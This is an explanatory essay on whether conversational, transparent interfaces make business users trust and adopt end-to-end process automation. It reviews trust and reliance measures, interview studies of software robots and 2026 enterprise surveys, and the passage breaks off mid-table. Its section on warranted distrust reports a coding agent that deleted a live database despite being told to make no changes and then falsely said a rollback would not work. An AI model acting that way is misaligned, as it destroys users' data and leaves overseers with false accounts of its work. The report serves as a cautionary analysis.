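# Whether transparent, conversational interfaces make business users trust and adopt end-to-end automation

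## The claim, and how trust, reliance and adoption are measured

Business process automation uses software to do an organisation's routine work, such as checking a loan application, paying an invoice or approving a business trip. Its best-known form is robotic process automation (RPA), in which software robots follow rules to operate other programs through their screens, clicking buttons and copying values between forms as a clerk would. RPA spread because a company can add it to old software without rewriting anything. But each robot handles a simple, repetitive task, and people still decide what happens between tasks. In end-to-end automation, software carries out the whole process, from first input to final action, and people do none of the steps in between.

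Developers use the term "business users" for people who run or depend on such processes. Examples are loan officers, buyers and managers who approve travel. They know their own field well but are not software or data specialists. *KModels* (2024), which describes a system for putting AI models into business applications, defines business users as the application's end users, who see the AI's output and use it in their daily routine.

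In 2020 a group at IBM Research argued that these users were holding end-to-end automation back, and that conversation could win them over. Rizk, Isahagian and colleagues (2020), in *A Conversational Digital Assistant for Intelligent Process Automation*, wrote that enterprises had not widely adopted end-to-end automation because business users did not trust it. Their remedy was an assistant that users could question and instruct in ordinary language. The argument breaks down into a premise and three links:

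- Premise: business users hold back from end-to-end automation because they distrust it.
- Conversation to transparency: users who can talk to the system see more of how it operates.
- Transparency to trust: users who see more of how it operates trust it more.
- Trust to adoption: users who trust it more are likelier to adopt more automation.

Transparency is how far users can see what a system has done, is doing and will do, and on what basis. An explanation is narrower and states or shows why a system produced a particular output or action. A system can offer many explanations and still be opaque, because an explanation can be wrong even when the output is right, as Raees and Papangelis note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance.

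Rizk and colleagues list limited accessibility and limited scope for customisation alongside distrust as obstacles to adoption. A conversational interface could remove the first two without changing trust. If a bank adds a chat window to its loan software and use goes up, the officers may trust the software more, or they may just find typing a sentence easier than learning five screens. Usage figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

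### The assistant and the evidence behind it

The IBM prototype, BPAssistant, ran inside the workplace chat program Slack. Most of its many components were chains of three steps. The "understand" step identifies what the user is asking for and picks out details such as a name or an amount. The "act" step does the work, generally through an RPA robot that queries a database or submits a form. The "respond" step turns the result into a sentence, a chart or a file. When a user types a message, a coordinating program sends it to every component, and each returns a provisional reply with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The coordinating program then runs the component or components that score highest. The provisional round prevents unselected components from taking actions that have effects outside the chat, such as sending an email or running a credit check.

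Rizk and colleagues tried the assistant on two simplified processes. In the loan case, one component reads values from a PDF application, and another applies the bank's rules and recommends approval or rejection. A loan officer can also ask for the top borrowers by average amount, plot incomes as a bar chart and export the data. In the travel case, an employee tells the assistant to submit a request, and the assistant fills in the form. A manager can approve the request by typing a short instruction, and it then goes to a director.

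They called each of these chains an agent. The word now usually means a system built on a language model that plans steps and acts through other software. Such a system has far more latitude than a chain whose order a developer fixed in advance.

Two features of the prototype fit poorly with the argument. First, it keeps a person in charge of each step, and its designers present it as automation with a human in the loop. Users could adopt it willingly and still refuse to let a process run end to end. Second, in the sample exchanges that Rizk and colleagues tabulate, users ask about borrowers, incomes and travel requests, but never about why the assistant produced an output or what it will do next. These exchanges give users easier access to business data without making the system itself transparent.

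The evaluation consists of sample conversations and the developers' observations of their prototype, and does not measure users' trust. They report that the prototype handled varied requests and that users no longer had to switch between interfaces or write formal database queries, but that developers had to do extra work to give each robot a conversational interface. They report no questionnaire, comparison with another interface or record of use over time. However, their stated research question was what a software framework needs to support automation through natural language, and the claim about trust was their motivation for building the prototype.

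The source for the premise is a two-page paper, *AI Trust in business processes* (2020), in which Jan, Ishakian and Muthusamy argue for explanations that take the structure of the business process into account. They "assert that a large reason for the lack of adoption" is that business users are risk-averse and do not implicitly trust AI models. They cite other publications for the low adoption but none for the distrust, and they present no data from users. Their subject is also slightly different, as they write mainly about models that predict how a process will turn out.

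For the step from trust to adoption, the IBM group cites *Towards enterprise-ready AI deployments* (Muthusamy, Slominski and Ishakian, 2019), a short proposal for introducing new versions of an AI model into a business application without breaking it. The design logs every call to the model, sends only a small share of traffic to a new version at first, and falls back to an older model or a case worker when confidence is low. Muthusamy and colleagues studied no users and did not discuss trust, though a cautious manager might well trust a deployment more for having these sensible precautions. Vinod Muthusamy co-wrote all three papers, so the first and last steps of the argument rely on its own authors' earlier statements. The steps between them, from conversation to transparency and from transparency to trust, have no citation.

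Other papers make the same argument. Rizk, Bhandwalder and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Conversational Assistant Framework for Business Process Automation*, an earlier paper on the same project, named trust and reliability as two of the main obstacles to adoption, but evaluated their framework on performance, coding overhead, scalability and overlap between components. *AI-Augmented Business Process Management Systems* (2022), a research manifesto, makes the stronger claim that acceptance requires trust and trust requires faithful explanations. This popular view may be correct, but it still needs to be tested by measuring trust separately from what users do.

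### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

The standard account of that difference comes from Lee and See's 2004 paper *Trust in automation*, which reviewed research on people working with autopilots, ship navigation and industrial plant. They define trust as an attitude, specifically the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. In everyday use, trust also means willingness to depend on a system when there is risk, but Lee and See treat that willingness as an intention that grows out of the attitude. This distinction matters less when designing a study, because researchers usually measure both by asking people questions.

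Reliance is behaviour, such as following the system's advice rather than overruling it, or letting it act rather than taking over. Lee and See set out a sequence in which beliefs about the automation shape trust, which is an attitude, trust shapes intention, and intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often interfere. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also affects reliance. People who are sure of their own skill and doubtful of the system tend to prefer manual control, while those who doubt themselves tend to prefer the automation. Reliance without trust matters just as much in an office, where a clerk whose employer has retired the old software will use the new software whether or not she trusts it.

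Lee and See want designers to aim for calibration, a match between people's trust in a system and what it can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability, or overtrust, leads people to rely on automation where they should not. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Trust that falls short of capability, or distrust, leads people to reject useful automation, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers.

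Users can calibrate their trust to a whole system or to each of its parts. A loan officer may trust the component that reads PDFs but doubt the one that applies lending rules. If the components differ in quality, that is better than having a single opinion of the whole assistant. Lee and See call this distinction between components functional specificity. They also want trust to change over time as the system's capability changes, and in proportion to those changes.

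People base their trust in a system on information about its performance (what it does, and how reliably), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). The IBM argument is mostly about process. A user who can question the assistant learns how it works, but may still not know how often it is wrong. Lee and See advise designers to show past performance as well. They report that a system's worst behaviour strongly affects trust, and that a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large constant error. A trust survey taken the week after a strange failure will therefore give different results from one taken a month before it.

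On this account, seeing more of a good system should raise a sceptic's trust. Seeing more of a poor one should lower it, and in that case the interface has worked. Lee and See's advice is to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They also collected evidence that trust responds to surface features with no obvious connection to capability, such as page layout and photographs. They warned that making a computer into a conversational partner may lead people to attribute human characteristics to it and so form false expectations. A chat interface can therefore raise trust without giving users better reasons to trust the system.

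The examples in that review are more than twenty years old, and automation has changed a great deal since. *Trusting Automation* (Chiou and Lee, 2023) revisited the subject to account for more capable automation and flatter workplaces. The distinction between attitude and behaviour has lasted, and the measures below depend on it.

### From questionnaires to reliance measures

Researchers usually measure trust by asking users to rate a handful of statements. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used four, rated on a seven-point scale. One was "The AI can be trusted to provide reliable support", and another concerned whether the AI would keep the user's best interests in mind. Answers to the four were consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha (a standard index of whether items measure the same thing) of 0.89. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*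 (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a conversational interface with a dashboard, a screen of charts, values and controls that users inspect for themselves. It measured trust with three parts of an established Trust in Automation questionnaire, which cover reliability and competence, understanding and predictability, and trust itself. Even a good questionnaire measures only the user's opinion of a system, and internal statistics such as alpha cannot show whether that opinion is warranted.

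Measuring reliance takes a different set-up, usually in two steps. The user decides a case alone, then sees the system's advice, then gives a final answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) writes out two simple measures that researchers compute from this procedure:

- Agreement fraction = final decisions that match the system's advice ÷ all decisions.
- Switch fraction = decisions the user switched to match the advice ÷ decisions where user and system first disagreed.

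Neither formula accounts for correctness, so a user who copies every answer from the system scores a perfect 1 on both, however bad the system is. Schemmer and colleagues include correctness by sorting the cases of disagreement into four outcomes.

| User's first answer | System's advice | User's final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
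| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Cases where user and system agree from the start drop out. If both said "approve" and the loan went through, nobody can tell whether the officer relied on the system or on her own judgement. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same four outcomes and the same exclusion. From the table come two ratios:

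- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + under-reliance).
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance).

RAIR is the share of cases in which the user switched to the system's answer, counting only cases where the user was wrong at first and the system was right. RSR is the share in which the user kept their own answer, counting only cases where the user was right at first and the system was wrong. Both run from 0 to 1. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. It would put both measures at 1, which Schemmer and colleagues regard as a theoretical goal. Judging case by case helps only when errors have a pattern that the user can detect. Some errors are random, and if all of them were, the best policy would be to follow whichever of the user and the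 system is right more often.

Suppose a loan officer must approve or reject 100 applications. She and the system agree on 80 from the start, and she keeps those answers. In 10 others she is right and the system is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 3, so RSR is 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3. In the last 10 she is wrong and the system is right, and she switches in 8, so RAIR is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. She has switched in 15 of 20 disagreements, a switch fraction of 0.75, and her final answers match the system's in 95 of 100 cases, an agreement fraction of 0.95. A manager would probably be pleased with that agreement fraction, even though the officer gave up seven of the ten correct answers that the system contradicted.

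Suppose the bank ran this exercise before and after a change of interface, and these figures come from the second run. The numbers are invented, but they are consistent with the formulas.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trust score, 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Agreement fraction | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Switch fraction | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| RAIR | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| RSR | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Correct final decisions in 20 disagreements | 11 | 11 |

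Trust, agreement and switching all increase, but the officer makes exactly as many correct decisions as before, because she corrects three more of her own errors and accepts three more of the system's. Schemmer and colleagues think this change in the kind of mistake matters ethically, because being unable to solve a case is different from being led by a system to abandon the right answer. It may also matter financially for a lender, if the errors she now accepts are the expensive ones.

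### How far a trust score predicts reliance

Schemmer and colleagues recruited 200 people online to judge 16 hotel reviews each as genuine or fake, first alone and then with AI advice. The researchers chose the reviews so that the advice was right exactly half the time. Participants who reported more trust switched more often to correct advice (higher RAIR), but also to wrong advice (lower RSR). The effects were small but statistically significant, with standardised coefficients of 0.06 for RAIR and −0.05 for RSR. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, so causation could partly run the other way, with people who had followed the advice rating the system as trustworthy to be consistent.

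Reliance can also change even when trust barely does. In the same experiment, highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised RAIR from about 30 to 39 per cent, while RSR did not change significantly and trust hardly changed. A team using only the questionnaire would have missed the effect on reliance.

RAIR and RSR need to be reported separately because an interface can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that only pointed to influential features. But they lowered RSR by somewhere between 1 and 25 per cent compared with no explanation.

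In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, which means it accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in their behaviour. A questionnaire therefore provides some information about reliance, but it is far too weak a measure to replace observing what people do. Participants who used the underlying evidence in their decisions also tended to report lower reliance on the system, so a low score in an office may come from a diligent user.

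After reviewing 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, Raees and Papangelis similarly conclude that trust scores do not show whether users rely on a system appropriately. Twenty of the studies used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used simulated AI. Business users have bosses, customers and liability, unlike a crowd worker paid a few pence per correct answer to sort hotel reviews, and it is hard to say whether this makes them rely on a system more or less.

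### Taking the measures into an office

RAIR and RSR do not by themselves tell a manager whether the user should be in the process at all. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate when user and system together beat the better of the two working alone. Leaving aside the cases where they agree from the start, the pair beats the system alone when

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases where the user was initially right and the system wrong in which the user kept their own answer. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases where the user was initially wrong and the system right in which the user switched to the system's answer. Users correctly keep their own answer over the system's more often than they wrongly do so when RSR × (cases where the user was right and the system wrong) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases where the user was wrong and the system right).

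The loan officer passes the test. She corrects 3 of the system's errors (0.3 × 10) and rejects 2 of its right answers (0.2 × 10), so she gets 11 of the 20 cases right, while she or the system alone would get 10. Suppose the system were instead right in 90 of every 100 disagreements and her habits stayed the same. She would then correct 3 errors and reject 18 right answers, and the pair would get 75 right, compared with 90 for the system alone. Her RSR and RAIR would be unchanged, but letting the software run alone would now be better, at least if all errors cost the same. This supports the advocates of end-to-end automation, and it depends on the system's accuracy, which a trust questionnaire does not measure.

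The two-step method also has drawbacks that grow outside the laboratory. Deciding alone first changes the task, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that it anchors people to their first answer, which would lower RAIR. At work, it doubles the effort on every case. The method also requires a known right answer, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and may never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

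A more basic difficulty with end-to-end automation is that all of these measures assume the system advises and a person makes the final decision. Where no person decides, there is no first answer to compare and no switch to count. An organisation can still have users decide a sample of cases before they see what the software did. Alternatively, Schemmer and colleagues suggest training a model on past human decisions and using its output as the user's first answer, though they accept that this only approximates how people behave.

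Adoption means continued use of a system in real work, so it needs to be measured separately from a stated intention to use the system and from reliance in any single case. The laboratory studies provide little evidence about adoption because, according to Raees and Papangelis, most of them score each interaction separately, and how reliance develops over time remains under-explored. Usage logs can fill some of that gap if someone also records whether users had a choice. Where the software is compulsory, frequent use shows that people followed the rule, and how often they redo the system's work by hand is more informative.

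## Finding out why business users hold back

The premise that distrust holds business users back was presented without data from users, but other researchers have interviewed people about software robots in banks, a finance department and an energy company. Some interviewees distrusted the robots, while others had complaints that more trust would not resolve. For example, a clerk may believe that a robot is perfectly accurate but still avoid it because she can do the work herself today and the robot won't finish until tomorrow.

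In July 2024 researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, to discuss trust in software robots. One working group defined trust as a user's willingness to give up control of a particular task (del Río Ortega, Marrella and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Trust between Humans and Software Robots in Robotic Process Automation*). That willingness depends on how unsure the user is about what the robot will do and how bad the consequences of a mistake would be. The group treated the robot's perceived value as a separate factor that also affects whether people intend to use it. It also noted that someone who uses a robot but rechecks all its work has not given up control.

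The group collected no data and has not validated its measure yet, but the distinction suggests a simple test. If a user would still refuse a robot that never made mistakes, something other than distrust of the robot is holding them back. The group also separated managers, who decide whether a robot will do a task, from employees, who have to work with it. Much of the available evidence comes from managers and technical specialists, even when it is about how employees feel.

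### Too little benefit for the effort

Reluctance to automate is easiest to study where automation is voluntary. In *Unlocking RPA potential*, Hoenderdos and van Triest (2024) studied an accounting unit of about 70 people in a large Dutch industrial company, where staff could ask three in-house developers to build them a robot but nobody had to use one. The researchers interviewed two managers, two developers, five employees who used robots and three who did not.

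The non-users complained that robots saved them no time and were unreliable, but said they did not fear for their jobs. One used to watch the accounting system for a certain kind of booking and now watched for emails from a robot that did the checking. This was just as much work, and the employee suspected that the company had automated the check just to tick a box. Another described robots that stopped when Outlook opened too slowly, or could no longer find a file after an update.

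Even an employee who used robots sympathised with colleagues who avoided the one that enters bookings. Its results appeared only the next day, so a part-timer might not see them for two or three days. The employee suggested letting anyone start the robot on demand and get a result in five or ten minutes, which would fix the problem without any need for explanation.

Users also have to put in work before a robot saves them any. One user enjoyed writing the specification for a robot but found it slow, because the document had to include every step, the robot's name and when it should run. The company did not measure what its robots saved, so it had no figures to show sceptics. Such figures could persuade someone who had overlooked a real benefit, but they would only confirm the complaint of the employee whose workload had stayed the same.

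Three non-users is a very small sample, and Hoenderdos and van Triest acknowledge that the non-users' tasks may have been less suited to robots. If so, their attitude was a reasonable response to their work, and a campaign to change that attitude would address the wrong problem.

### Habit, and whether information changes it

Status quo bias is a stronger preference for the current way of doing things than its merits justify. The usual advice for overcoming it is to give people more information about the change or tell them about successes elsewhere. Zubler, François and Plattfaut (2025), in *Old Ways or New Bots*, tested both remedies on 150 people with links to nonprofit organisations, recruited online and through personal contacts. Everyone read a general introduction to RPA. Participants were then randomly assigned to receive a text on its benefits for nonprofits, a success story about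 a New York charity, both texts or neither. The researchers used lightly edited real marketing material for the texts and measured attitudes afterwards on seven-point scales.

The extra information had no significant effect on any of the four attitudes Zubler and colleagues measured: fear of loss, perceived net benefit, the influence of other people's opinions, and control. The success story slightly raised perceived net benefit, with a coefficient of 0.193 (p = 0.014), but had no significant effect on the other three. Even that result may be a false positive, because they ran eight tests, and eight independent tests at the 5 per cent level will produce at least one false positive about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34).

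They also estimated how strongly each attitude was associated with how useful and how easy to use people expect a technology to be. These two expectations are standard predictors of whether people intend to use it.

| Attitude | Link to expected usefulness | Link to expected ease |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | 0.537 | 0.290 |
| Control | 0.280 | 0.535 |
| Fear of loss | 0.074 (not significant) | 0.016 (not significant) |
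| Others' opinions | 0.043 (not significant) | 0.052 (not significant) |

Expected usefulness had a coefficient of 0.537 with intention, and expected ease had a coefficient of 0.229. Multiplying the coefficients along each path and adding the products gives about 0.35 for net benefit (0.537 × 0.537 + 0.290 × 0.229) and 0.27 for control (0.280 × 0.537 + 0.535 × 0.229). By the same calculation, the success story raised intention by only about 0.07 of a standard deviation.

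Net benefit means what people expect to gain relative to the cost of changing. Control means having the skills and resources to cope with the change, which plausibly makes a robot seem easier to use. Only the texts were randomly assigned, so the links between attitudes and intention are correlations within one questionnaire, and someone who likes the idea of robots will probably give high ratings throughout. The paper's discussion section also states that control had no significant influence in the experiment, but this contradicts the coefficients in the paper's own results, which are the better guide.

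The experiment is weak evidence about habit in particular, because it left out people's investment in their existing routines. It also did not measure trust. Declining a system because it is not worth the trouble is hardly a bias, and Zubler and colleagues concede that practitioners objected to their model on this point.

To explain these results, they interviewed eleven people connected with RPA at a municipal energy supplier. Two departments had used the same software, but sales had several robots running and was building more, while purchasing had ended up with none. Attitudes towards RPA were fairly positive in both. Purchasing had chosen a complicated process, lost the employee in charge, run into licence problems and found nobody in-house to train to look after the robot. A department can fail to adopt automation for reasons like these even if its staff don't distrust the technology.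 The interviewees also didn't seem attached to their old routines. One was delighted that a robot had replaced the spreadsheets she used to maintain by hand.

Success stories made little impression here either, and the head of the purchasing project remarked that a consultant can always find an example that works. The company's trainers had more faith in showing employees a running robot and then reading through its script, which lists each button it presses and each field it fills. Zubler and colleagues call this transparency about the nature of RPA and suspect that its absence explains why their written information had no effect. This gives some support for making systems more visible, but it rests on the trainers' opinion of their own course. It also concerns robots that follow a fixed script, and an agent that plans its steps as it goes has no complete script to read beforehand.

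### The threat to jobs, and to the better parts of a job

Fear of losing their jobs is an obvious reason for users to hold back, but people seldom admit to it. Interviewees at the energy company noticed this fear in colleagues, especially older ones, but never in themselves. One Dutch non-user did not think that robots led directly to job losses, but pointed out that the department had shrunk from well over 20 people in 2014 to ten or twelve, with the same amount of work. Hoenderdos and van Triest accept that the threat of job losses may have mattered more than their interviewees suggested.

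Assuming that employees are afraid of automation can cause harm. In *How to Trust a Bot*, Syed and Wynn (2020) interviewed six people who worked closely with RPA, for about 90 minutes each. Five worked in banking, financial services or insurance in Australia and Sri Lanka. One interviewee described a project team that had not consulted the employee whose work it was automating, and guessed that the team expected her to feel threatened. The employee knew details of the process that would have prevented many of the robot's later problems.

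Fear may also affect how people judge a robot's work. *What if your colleague is a bot?* (Waizenegger and Techatassanasoontorn, 2023) summarises interviews with employees and automation staff at a financial institution in New Zealand. Employees who had seen robots as a burden and a threat before they arrived tended to be dissatisfied with their performance afterwards. Those who saw them as teammates or a source of new ideas worked closely with the automation team and were happier with the results. Attitude may not explain the whole difference, because close cooperation may have produced better robots. When an employee complains about errors, a manager should compare the complaint with the robot's error log. If the log shows no errors, the complaint may come from the employee's worry about their job.

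Automation can take away the parts of a job that people value, even when they keep the job. For *What Do You See in Your Bot?*, Oshri and Plugge (2021) conducted 15 interviews at KAS Bank in the Netherlands, where five robots had taken over work in 20 processes. There were hardly any redundancies, but staff resented losing ownership of tasks and having to fix what the robots could not finish. In a trial, a robot returned 20 per cent of transactions as exceptions. The bank wanted a robot to handle 2,000 transactions a week, so at that rate staff would have 400 a week to repair.

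Before automation, these employees had judged the incoming data and entered it themselves. Afterward, they received a list of failures and had to work out what had gone wrong, though they could see little of the original data. Some moved into improving the bank's processes, and others looked for different work. Showing them the original data would make the repairs easier, but a job that consists of repairs might still be worse than the one they had before.

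Managers at the energy company considered cutting jobs, decided against it and told staff that this was not their goal. Such an assurance addresses employees' fear of losing their jobs, at least if they believe their managers, whereas an explanation of how a robot reads invoices does not.

### Errors, accountability and loss of control

Employees in the Dutch company remained responsible for a process after it was automated. Non-users worried that they would not be able to interpret the transactions inside it, and that knowledge would be lost when the person responsible left. At KAS Bank, staff had to check the robots' reports before they went to clients. The premise looks most plausible in these cases, because people have to answer for errors they may be unable to detect. However, none of these studies measured the fear of blame separately, or tested whether people would use robots more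 if someone else took the blame.

The clearest complaint about visibility comes from one of Syed and Wynn's interviewees. An employee who gives work to a colleague can ask how it is going, but with the robot, users might see nothing for 24 hours, and they did not necessarily trust that what went in would match what came out. A conversational interface or a progress bar could tell them how the work was going. Syed and Wynn note that all their interviewees had technical backgrounds, so this is mostly a specialist's account of how other people felt.

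The same interviewees described users who expected too much and blamed robots for problems that began elsewhere. Some users started a robot, locked their screens and went for a break, so the robot could not find the buttons it needed. Others forgot to upload a file and reported that the robot was down. In one organisation, staff had recorded customers' names in different formats, so the robot failed to find existing customers and created duplicates. Clearer information about what a robot needs would help with such mistakes. But the specialists may have been too quick to blame the users, since a robot that stops working when someone locks their screen also has a design problem.

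Users' main worry when handing over a task was whether technical staff would be there if the robot failed. One organisation kept the vendor's staff on the office floor for three months and had one or two users shadow the robot until its errors reached zero. The organisation's representative said the hands-on support built users' confidence. The robot also became more reliable during this period, so greater trust would have been justified.

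One finding favours end-to-end automation. Syed and Wynn connect trust problems with "attended" robots, which need a person's help during the task. An interviewee said compliance work had gone more smoothly because the robot ran on schedule with no human intervention. Eliminating handovers avoids many of the annoyances the other interviewees described, but it may also remove the people who would have noticed an error.

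### What seeing an error does to trust

Some reluctance begins only after people have watched a system at work. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied this in five experiments with a common design:

1. Participants faced a forecasting task, such as predicting how well MBA students would do from their application details. A statistical model made the same forecasts, and was more accurate than the human forecasters.
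2. Some participants saw how the model performed, some saw how a human performed (usually themselves), some saw both and some saw neither.
3. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or the human's would determine their bonus in the next round.

Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants who had seen a model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat a human. Participants lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. Participants also thought people were better than models at learning from mistakes, which would make a model's error look more like a permanent defect.

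Transparency could reduce use instead of increasing it. Lee and See want users to see a system's past performance, which includes its errors. If people judge those errors more harshly than their own, seeing them could lead people to reject a system that does the job better than they do.

Other experiments found the reverse. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, asked people to make estimates, such as someone's weight from a photograph. Participants then saw advice that supposedly came either from an algorithm or from other people, and could revise their answers. The researchers measured how far they moved:

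Weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 70 kilograms, sees advice of 80 and settles on 75 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Participants gave advice more weight when they believed an algorithm had produced it. This preference weakened when they chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than between an algorithm's and another person's. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered.

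The two sets of findings are compatible because the situations differed. Logg and colleagues' participants had generally not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and most could move their estimates part of the way towards its advice. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to either hand over the decision entirely or keep it. A loan officer facing end-to-end automation is experienced, compares the system with her own work, has perhaps seen it fail, and must hand over the whole process. All of these conditions make aversion more likely. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people accept an imperfect model more readily if they can adjust its forecasts, which end-to-end automation does not normally allow.

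Every forecaster makes errors, so it is a mistake to abandon the better one after a single miss. In clerical work, by contrast, a robot that copies invoice numbers should get practically all of them right, and one wrong number may be good evidence that something is broken. Even so, people don't always reject a tool that makes errors. One of Syed and Wynn's interviewees described a robot that was only about 70 per cent accurate, but its users were very happy with it because it saved them time.

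Researchers have also recorded re-manualisation, in which companies withdraw robots and give the work back to people. Agostinelli, Bisconti and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Trust in Software Robots for Robotic Process Automation*, attribute it to a lack of trust. In the Dagstuhl report edited by del Río Ortega and colleagues, the management researcher Artur Modliński says instead that firms do this when robots fail to deliver the expected benefits. If Modliński is right, returning to manual work may be good management, and a more persuasive interface would only have delayed it.

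### What companies allowed agents to do in 2026

Companies were cautious in 2026 about agents built on language models. Two surveys give some idea of how cautious, though the respondents in both were people who buy or manage technology.

VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, ran a survey through its own research arm. It asked whether organisations let agents make certain changes to live software or systems based on automated tests alone, without human review. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that 56 per cent of respondents at organisations using autonomous agents said in August that they already allowed this or were building towards it within a year, down from 75 per cent in July. The share expecting to keep human review rose from 20 to 42 per cent.

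The headline figure includes plans as well as current practice. In August, 32 per cent of respondents already allowed unreviewed changes for specific low-risk agents or changes, and another 24 per cent were building towards it. August's sample was 140 VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and July's was a separate group. Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 53 per cent of respondents in August and 44 per cent in July. The fall also appeared among those decision-makers, from 88 to 61 per cent, so their larger share of August's sample does not fully explain it. But one month's change between two self-selected groups is weak evidence of a trend, and the survey did not establish a cause.

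The other survey comes from the research arm of PYMNTS, a news outlet covering payments. In May it questioned 60 senior technology executives at American companies with revenue of at least a billion dollars on topics including the access they give AI agents. *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that all the wholesale firms, 90 per cent of retailers and 85 per cent of construction firms limited agents to looking things up. Another 5 per cent of retailers let agents act with human approval, and no company allowed fully autonomous action. If the 60 firms were split evenly between the three sectors, that 5 per cent is one retailer.

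The two surveys asked about different things, so VentureBeat's 32 per cent does not contradict PYMNTS's zero. Permission to release a low-risk software change after it passes a test is much narrower than permission to act autonomously in general. Both surveys also show companies continuing to use AI while restricting what it may do. For example, the wholesale firms in the PYMNTS survey used AI for 35 of the 75 tasks it tracked.

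Neither survey shows whether buyers or loan officers trust agents. If a company limits its agents to look-up, its loan officers cannot adopt end-to-end automation even if they want to, and a chat interface will not change the policy. At the Dutch accounting unit, by contrast, managers allowed robots but some staff declined them. Anyone introducing automation therefore needs to ask both managers and staff, and should not substitute a manager's account of why staff are reluctant for the staff's own.

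### When distrust is warranted

Companies have good reasons for caution. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than a thousand executives and companies, although he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced a stricter separation between test and live databases.

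Lemkin had a conversational interface throughout. When he asked about recovering the data, the agent replied that a rollback would not work. He tried one anyway, and it worked. So he could question the system in plain language and still get a false account of its work, which he discovered by checking the database.

Such failures affect other products too. In VentureBeat's August survey, 61 per cent of respondents whose organisations test agents and other language-model features before release said that in the previous year at least one had passed and then caused a failure that customers saw. As Plumb reports it, this figure is the share of organisations with any such failure, not an error rate, and an organisation with a hundred agents has more chances to be counted than one with two. But it shows that passing a company's own tests is a weak guarantee. A manager who has seen this happen has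 reason to want human review, and making the same test results easier to read should not change her mind.

Restricting an agent to looking up information can also give customers worse service, if the agent would make fewer serious errors than the staff who do the work now. A company can check this by comparing the errors the agent and its staff make on the same kind of case, weighted by the harm they cause. If the agent does better, reluctance to use it may be algorithm aversion. But the reluctant users may be right if the agent does worse or nobody has made the comparison, and trying to win their trust would then be a mistake.

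### Diagnosing the reason

Staff are unlikely to give their real reasons if their manager is listening. Hoenderdos and van Triest approached employees directly, without letting management choose them, and promised anonymity. A company can do the same, preferably with an interviewer from outside the automation team. Questions about a particular task will produce more useful answers than questions about trust in general. The interviewer can ask what happened the last time the employee used the robot, who had to fix it, and whether the employee would use it if it never made a mistake. The interviewer can then compare the answers with error logs and with how long the work takes by hand. The same person may have more than one reason for holding back.

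| Reason | How it shows | Could more visibility address it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of answering for errors | The user rechecks everything and asks who will fix failures | Partly. It makes checking easier but does not change who takes the blame |
| Loss of control | The user keeps asking for progress, or does the task by hand to choose when it happens | Partly. It answers questions about progress but does not let the user start, stop or correct the work |
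| Threat to the job | The user withholds details of the process, or criticises a robot whose error log is clean | No. The employer has to settle what will happen to jobs |
| Too little benefit | The user tries the system and stops, or reports the same workload as before | Only if there is a real benefit that the user has missed |
| Habit | The user has never tried the system and has no specific complaint | Perhaps. A live demonstration seems more promising than written information |
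| Seeing the system fail | The user describes a particular failure and stopped using the system after it | Yes, if someone has fixed the fault and the record shows it. A record of further errors may reduce use |
| Company restrictions | Staff are willing, but the system may only look things up | Not through the staff's interface. Managers need evidence of how the system performs in real work |

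## Deciding which actions the user must approve or can change

A user can watch a robot work and still have no way to stop it. Anyone introducing automation therefore has to decide which actions the software may take alone, which need a user's approval and which the user can change.

### Between manual work and full automation

A clerk can read an invoice, match it to an order and pay it by hand, or software can do all of this without her, with at least five arrangements in between.

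| Arrangement | What happens to the invoices | Cost in time | Demand on attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The software recommends payment and the clerk pays | High, because she still carries out every payment | She judges every recommendation |
| Plan approval | The software lists its steps for a batch, and the clerk approves or edits the list before it starts | One review per batch | She has to foresee errors from a description |
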